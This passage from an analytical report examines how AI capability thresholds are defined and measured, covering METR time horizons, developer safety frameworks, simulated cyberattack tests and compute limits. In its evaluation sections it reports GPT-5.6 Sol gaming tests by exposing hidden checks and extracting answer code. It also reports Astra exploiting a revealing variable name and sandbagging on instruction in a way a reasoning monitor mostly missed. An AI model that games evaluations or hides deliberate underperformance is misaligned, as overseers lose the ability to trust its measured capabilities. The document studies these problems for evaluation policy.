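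The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so "Competent" English writing means writing better than half of fluent, literate adults. The AGI score discussed earlier uses a different reference point, a well-educated adult. Percentiles also don't show how large the differences in performance are. If professionals in a field are closely matched, a slight improvement can move a system from the 50th percentile to the 90th. The top level includes both a system barely better than the best person and one a thousand times better.

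In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object that choosing the tasks is a value judgement, which definitions of AGI tend to present as a technical matter. They criticise Morris and colleagues' grid for excluding physical tasks without explanation, since these are no harder to test. Morris and colleagues do give some reasons, including that physical abilities lag behind and that most definitions leave them out. Whether the exclusion is harmless depends on the threshold's purpose. It matters little for a threshold on cyber-attack, but a regulator worried about laboratory work might want to include some physical tasks.

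### Turning success rates into human time

METR's time horizon measures AI performance in hours of human work instead of percentiles. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the human time for most tasks as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.

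The model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

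Take two hypothetical systems that both have a 50% horizon of four hours. Alder's slope $\beta$ is 0.69, and Birch's is half that.

| Human time for the task | Alder's chance of success | Birch's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |

Alder and Birch have the same 50% horizon, so a cut-off based on it would not distinguish them. A cut-off on the 80% horizon would rank Alder higher, because its 80% horizon is one hour and Birch's is fifteen minutes. But Birch is three times as likely as Alder to finish a task that takes a person 64 hours, so it is more worrying if one success is enough to do harm.

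A buyer might prefer a 99% horizon, which for Alder would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish one, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

METR's data also show how consistent a model is from one attempt to the next. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the mixed third, raising the share of tasks solved at least once to around two thirds, unless GPT-5 can occasionally solve some of the tasks it always failed in METR's runs. Six straight failures on a task are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%.

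The name also misleads people into thinking that a model with a two-hour horizon works unattended for two hours. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

### Recent values and the end of the scale

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since it was published, measured horizons have grown from under two hours to at least sixteen.

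| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

These values don't all come from the same set of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026 and re-estimated fourteen models. The new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

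METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long. If a model solved three of those five, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would run from 15% to 95%. METR therefore has almost no tasks for testing whether a model meets a 24-hour cut-off.

The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that these times are more often guessed than measured. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, but Cotra does not take that number literally, partly because its confidence interval was wide.

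In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer, by METR's estimates, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

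Completion time alone is not enough to measure performance on tasks such as designing an evaluation. Two people may each spend a day on the task and produce work of very different quality, so someone has to judge the results before their times can be usefully compared. Automatic scoring can overstate a model's performance even on ordinary software tasks. In other work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

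### Whose hours count

METR's human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior familiarity with it. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its times probably overstate how long the work would take a professional doing it as part of their job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the estimated gap at up to tenfold. If the gap were tenfold, a task METR timed at sixteen hours would take an expert in the field about an hour and a half.

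Failed human attempts have the opposite effect. Suppose that, besides the three people who finished in one, two and four hours, a fourth gave up after eight. METR's average leaves out the fourth person. Counting that attempt as eight hours, the least time that person could have needed to finish, raises the task's length from two hours to 2.8.

In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

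Such errors affect a threshold much more than a trend. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same, but models can end up on the other side of a fixed cut-off. An error of 2.3 times would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of about 5 or 28 hours. With horizons doubling every four to seven months, it would change the date when models cross the threshold by roughly five to eight months. The trend could also be distorted if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

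An hour of human work also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who set an early warning at 3 minutes and the real threshold at 30 would get far less notice than they might expect from a tenfold gap.

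All this mainly concerns software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A description such as "a sixteen-hour model" is therefore incomplete without the field of work.

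### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three time horizons from one set of runs. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the contents of a secret set of checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

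| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above a 16-hour cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol falls below a 16-hour cut-off, slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6. Either of the other rules would put it above the cut-off.

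The standard rule of marking cheating as failure is hard to defend as an upper bound for a threshold on best performance, because a model that cheats on a task may have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because copying an answer doesn't show that it could work the answer out. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, though it seems the most neutral choice. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

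Better elicitation might narrow the gap. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could reword the tasks and rerun them. The cheating is also evidence of a skill, since a model that finds bugs in its test environment might find them elsewhere. A cyber threshold might reasonably count that skill, provided someone specified this before the test.

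METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review.

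Two months before its November update, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 by asking whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It said it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold.

### Test hours and working hours

Developers have also begun to measure human time on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company.

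| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the October figures, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. On these rough numbers, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by only about three minutes, so agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two bands are too few to confirm that success follows a logistic curve, and both 80% estimates lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given agents a different mix of tasks in October than in March.

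Naam arrives at similar time horizons from more detailed data. At 80% success, they are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

The two sides of his comparison differ in several ways. The extrapolated horizons go beyond anything METR measured. METR's human times also come from people new to the task, while a company's estimates may assume someone who knows the code. Knowing the code might explain a factor of ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four. Messier work probably explains much of the rest. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for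 the software that runs finished models.

Which set of hours a threshold should use depends on the activity it covers. A company deciding whether to hand its research to agents needs to know how often they succeed on its own messy projects. An attacker can choose the cleanest targets and check automatically whether an intrusion worked, so METR's tidy tasks may be a better guide to how well agents would perform in cyberattacks.

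### Whether "human-level" is the right cut-off

*Taboo "human-level intelligence"* recommends dropping the term because people differ widely in ability, and a system can be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. The phrase also makes it easy to dismiss a system for lacking some human skill or for losing to the best experts in a field, even though no human is the best at everything.

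A missing skill is reassuring only if the harm depends on it. Chess programs probably overtook the world's best players while still judging positions less well, because they could search many more moves. A machine can similarly make up for weak persuasion by sending more messages. Suppose a human fraudster sends 100 messages and fools 10% of the recipients, while a system sends 10,000 and fools only 2%. The human gets 10 victims and the system gets 200, yet the system would score far below human level on any test that scored one message at a time.

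Nor does beating humans make a system dangerous. Stockfish is better at chess than anyone alive and threatens nobody.

A commenter on the post defends the term as a rough label for systems that are not obviously below or above people across a broad range of abilities. The author replies that passing the median person would be no more of a turning point than passing someone with an IQ of 95 or 126. This seems right for general ability, since nothing known about AI systems suggests that they change suddenly at the human average.

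Some defences, though, do rely on human limits. A bank that asks customers a few questions by telephone assumes that an impostor can't keep up a convincing voice and story for thousands of calls a day. If an AI system can sustain that many calls, the protection fails at about the point where the system matches a competent human caller. A threshold set at human performance makes sense in this case because matching a human is part of how the harm would happen.

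People also understand human comparisons without training. A minister can easily picture a task that takes a software engineer two days, but can't interpret an index value of 150 without seeing other models' values. Cotra considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive. It is the only unit in use that would let legislators, engineers and voters discuss the same threshold.

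A threshold stated in hours of human work is easy to picture, but people can read too much into it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts about METR's chart that imply AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects the inference that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do everyone's job, since most jobs involve other people, prior context and results that no program can score. A regulator can keep the familiar unit and avoid much of this confusion by naming the task as well as the hours, for example "finds and exploits a flaw in a bank's network that would take a professional two days". Evaluators already compare models with experts on specific tasks in biology and cyber-attack.

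### Definitions based on money

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most work that has economic value. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. Both use humans as the reference but take their tasks from the labour market. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this choice treats other kinds of work as less valuable.

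Other definitions set the threshold as a sum of money. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly once tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. Mustafa Suleyman, a technology executive, suggested testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

Profit is easy to audit, but it depends on prices, competitors and the law as well as on the system. Morris and colleagues object that economic definitions seem to require a system to be in use before it counts, even though it may be capable of valuable work that nobody has yet allowed it to do. Profit is therefore a very late signal for safety, because a model earns nothing if its developer withholds it from use because it is dangerous.

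Suleyman's test could be run before a wide release, but it would be unreliable if only the best of several attempts counted. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake has a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. If ten copies of a system each placed such a bet, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed without any business skill.

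## Thresholds set separately for biology, cyber and AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each list a few kinds of severe harm, such as a biological attack. To decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, they set separate thresholds for each kind of harm instead of using profit, human percentiles or a general score. A model can therefore cross one threshold and stay below the others. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, one level lower (High) in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

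### The current thresholds

Most of these thresholds are verbal descriptions. The ones below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer and threshold | Condition |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
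| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without people |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
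| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic, automated research | It could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
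| Google DeepMind, cyber | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | It has already made AI progress substantially faster, or it could fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

The companies disagree on which domains need a threshold. Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has an exploratory one for manipulating people's beliefs. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues found the same mismatch in the 2025 versions.

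Words such as "many", "significantly" and "severe" have no number attached, but Anthropic is more specific about CB-2. The well-funded team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, the experts number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's baseline for the team is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could release ten models, each adding a little danger, without ever crossing a threshold.

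In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

### A threshold on the speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual in including a numerical condition. Models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. They also cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

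Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the threshold is two years of normal growth in a single year, or a factor of $g^2$. In Anthropic's example, normal growth is ninefold a year and the doubled rate is 81-fold. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

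Anthropic's policy doesn't name a measure of overall capability for this test. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has recently risen by about 14 points a year, a doubling would mean about 28 points a year. After six months at that rate, the best model would be 7 points above the old trend, which is roughly the width of the index's uncertainty interval for a recent model. The doubling could therefore continue for half a year before the index showed it clearly. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. This would allow an earlier verdict, but the verdict would depend on a forecast.

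In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, the index might still rise by 14 points a year with AI tools, but by only 7 without them. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic does not count this because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just continue. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

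### Biology tests without a formula

For biology, OpenAI sets a numerical cut-off for each test but not for the overall judgment of a model's capability level. It used four sets of questions about laboratory work to test whether Astra had reached the High level. On three of them, the cut-off is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the cut-off is the score that experts' most common answers would earn.

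| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and marking those refusals wrong would make the models look less capable than they are. This rule determines whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge test. The percentages imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined 16, at least in part. It would have needed ten of those 16 to reach the cut-off. Since it got 38 of the other 44 right, it would probably have passed had it answered the declined questions, if they were no harder than the rest.

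OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, as a precaution, because three of its test results were above the cut-offs. It gave no rule for how many tests a model has to pass. It also suspects that two of the three tests are saturated, and says that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tasks that involve predicting experimental results, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, Astra predicted how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would assemble. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the cut-off of 0.6. OpenAI set the cut-offs for the other three tasks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says that setting them is difficult.

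OpenAI is retiring two older tests for the same level. In one, a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra inferred from a software variable whose name included "single_true" that only one would bind. Astra still scored zero, against an old cut-off of 30%.

A score below a cut-off is also evidence of low capability only if the model did its best. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

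### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

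Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at that level, making it the first OpenAI model to be placed there. The company released Astra two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

Automated tests contributed less to this verdict than their scores might suggest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. But OpenAI suspects some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

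OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The cyber tests, unlike the biology tests, had no published cut-offs for the Critical level.

The most direct evidence came from two trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

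Two trials do not obviously cover the "many hardened real-world critical systems" that the first Critical condition requires. In broader tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

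OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many", or why its own trials outweighed Astra's failures in Irregular's tests. One defence is that a threshold on best performance needs only successes. OpenAI's trials also gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and web access, while Irregular tested without the public internet. Another company could have rated Astra only High on the same results. OpenAI used its discretion to choose the stricter rating, which delayed its own product.

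### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. One of its thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out that ability. The model had also saturated all of the company's cyber tests.

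Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees because the research tests could no longer rule out the ability. It decided that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that it was uncertain.

Employees who use a model every day see how it fails on long, messy projects, which a saturated test cannot show. Google DeepMind makes a related argument in its framework, saying it may judge the AI research threshold partly by its own progress. Outsiders may try harder than the company to get help with biology from a model, but they are unlikely to try harder to speed up AI research.

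A survey of 16 employees is still weak evidence. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had agreed, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. The employees were also judging their own company's product, and outsiders could not repeat the survey as they can rerun a benchmark.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of Opus 4.6 but handled uncertainty about the threshold differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High level for cyber, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. In effect, OpenAI compared the cut-off with the top of the plausible range for $C(m)$, while Anthropic compared it with the middle. As with the intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index, developers have to specify in the written threshold which point in the range to use.

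Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. The July 2026 version has no separate threshold for entry-level research work, only the higher one for replacing all its researchers or doubling the rate of progress. But Anthropic says there that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding.

### A 32-step attack and three ways to score it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, avoids some of this vagueness by measuring progress through a complete simulated attack. The test is to take over a corporate network in 32 steps, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and that a later version completed it in six of ten.

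With only ten attempts each, these results are compatible with true completion rates of 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one, so the improvement could be chance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "can complete" the same simulation, which could mean anything from one success in ten attempts to ten.

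A regulator could base a threshold on whether a system ever completes the task, on its completion rate or on the average number of steps it completes. To compare these options, suppose that a system has the same chance $q$ of succeeding at each step and that one failure ends the attempt. The completion rate for all 32 steps is then $q^{32}$.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Completion rate | Chance of any completion in ten attempts |
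|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% | 97% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% | Nearly 100% |

The average number of steps gives the earliest warning, because it doubles between the first two rows while completions are still rare. Near the end, a two-point gain in reliability per step doubles the completion rate. By then the any-completion test is almost at its maximum, so it can show little further improvement.

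The average can also rank systems in the wrong order. For example, Alder might complete the first 24 steps every time but lack the skill for the 25th, while Birch might finish three attempts in ten and stop after 12 steps in the others. Alder would then average 24 steps and Birch 18, even though only Birch ever takes over the network.

For a danger threshold, it seems best to count a task as solved if the model completes it at least once within a stated number of attempts, since an attacker can usually try again. The average suits a lower alert threshold, and the completion rate helps to estimate what each successful attack would cost. On another of Irregular's tests, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. Astra would therefore cross a 75% cut-off if the measure were the share of scenarios solved at least once,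 but not if it were the average success rate.

### Deriving a level from success rates

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to turn many such results into one level. The evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty, runs each one several times and plots the success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The evaluator then reads off the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

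| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's success rate | 98% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 2% |

If we connect these invented points with straight lines, Alder's curve crosses 10% at a difficulty of 4.4 and 50% at 2.9. If danger begins at difficulty 4, Alder is dangerous by the 10% standard but safe by the 50% standard. METR's time horizon works in much the same way, except that it measures difficulty by how long tasks take people.

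A low success rate suits a threshold based on best performance, but finding the difficulty level that matches it takes more testing. A short series of runs may include no successes and lead the evaluator to place the level too low. The result also depends on the tasks' difficulty ratings, because a task that people find hard and machines find easy can raise the measured success rate for hard tasks. Irregular accepts that a single level loses information but considers one number necessary for many practical decisions.

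Irregular derives a level for each skill separately, then compares the levels with a threat model. An attack may have several routes, each needing its own combination of skills, and a system poses the risk if it meets every requirement of at least one route. For example, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant on its own to an autonomous attack on a large corporate network, but it becomes much more dangerous alongside even basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

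Astra's results on Irregular's shorter exercises show why the combination matters. Its average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in avoiding detection. Astra could not take a route that needs 90% in all three, but it could take one against an unmonitored target, where it would not need to avoid detection.

### Benchmark scores as triggers

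Some developers have tried much simpler rules. In 2024 Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, used a score on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark, as a trigger in its safety policy. Anyone can check such a rule by running the benchmark. But a general coding score is an indirect guide to the danger of an attack and a poor one to biological risk.

The largest developers have moved towards using scores as evidence instead of automatic triggers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests it specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is still well short of each threshold. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also dropped a sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not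 yet support a precise figure.

OpenAI's cyber tests went out of date even faster. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High in cyber for the first time. By September it had retired two of the tests it used to assess that level, a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark of known software flaws, because its models had saturated them.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company examines a model more closely when it reaches an alert threshold, involving outside experts where needed. If the company then decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company choose a new one after seeing the model's score.

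### Who decides that a model has crossed

In each of these cases, the developer judged its own model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on risk assessments. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind leaves decisions to an "appropriate governance function" and says its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

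Critics object that such thresholds put few limits on a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

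Vague wording also makes the law harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, but the state would struggle to prove in court that a company had misjudged whether help was "significant".

Transformer argues that no developer should make the final decision, citing GPT-5.5. The UK institute found a way around all of that model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Anthropic agrees in principle that outside bodies should judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, and is experimenting with external reviews. It requires one if the independent trust asks for it, or if its model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public risk report omits important information.

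Developers reply that a fixed score would be obsolete within months, and the tests they have retired support that claim. Chris Painter of METR says evaluators are racing to build new methods, and warns that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

If every new model passes a test that was supposed to indicate danger, the cut-off may have been too low, or every new model may be dangerous. A developer that retires the test has to show that the cut-off was too low, and a survey of its own staff is poor evidence for that.

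Tests can change often without the developer setting the cut-offs. An outside body could approve both the tests and the cut-offs shortly before each major model's evaluation, then publish them with the results. Each cut-off would need to last for only one release. For Astra, OpenAI would have had to state in July how many hardened systems counted as "many", before anyone knew which ones the model could break into.

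## Limits set on training compute or prediction error

Nobody can test a model until its developer has built it, so a regulator who wants to act earlier has to rely on information available before or during training. Developers can calculate training compute from their plans before they start, and they can measure log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next token, during training. Both are proxies for $C(m)$, the best performance that testers might find later, and a threshold on either is useful only to the extent that the proxy tracks that performance.

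### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This threshold rises whenever a leading company produces a better model, so capabilities that qualified a year ago may not qualify today. The definition also leaves open how to classify a model that matches the most advanced models at mathematics but is worse at cyber-attacks.

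Comparing models in this way takes time and test results, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate models that used less compute, and it can change the figure. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026.

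For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

$$F \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's figure.

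In the United States the usual figure is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. It set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered some of the specialised protein models that a general capability score misses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then used $10^{26}$ FLOP to define a "frontier model" in a law that took effect in January 2026 and lets the state fine developers for violating their own safety frameworks. Under that law, the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the first training run.

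### Compute as a ranking

Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. A training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP costs millions of dollars and needs a large number of chips, so it is hard to hide, and the rule rarely affects small companies. An estimate of training compute also doesn't depend on prompts, harnesses or the number of attempts.

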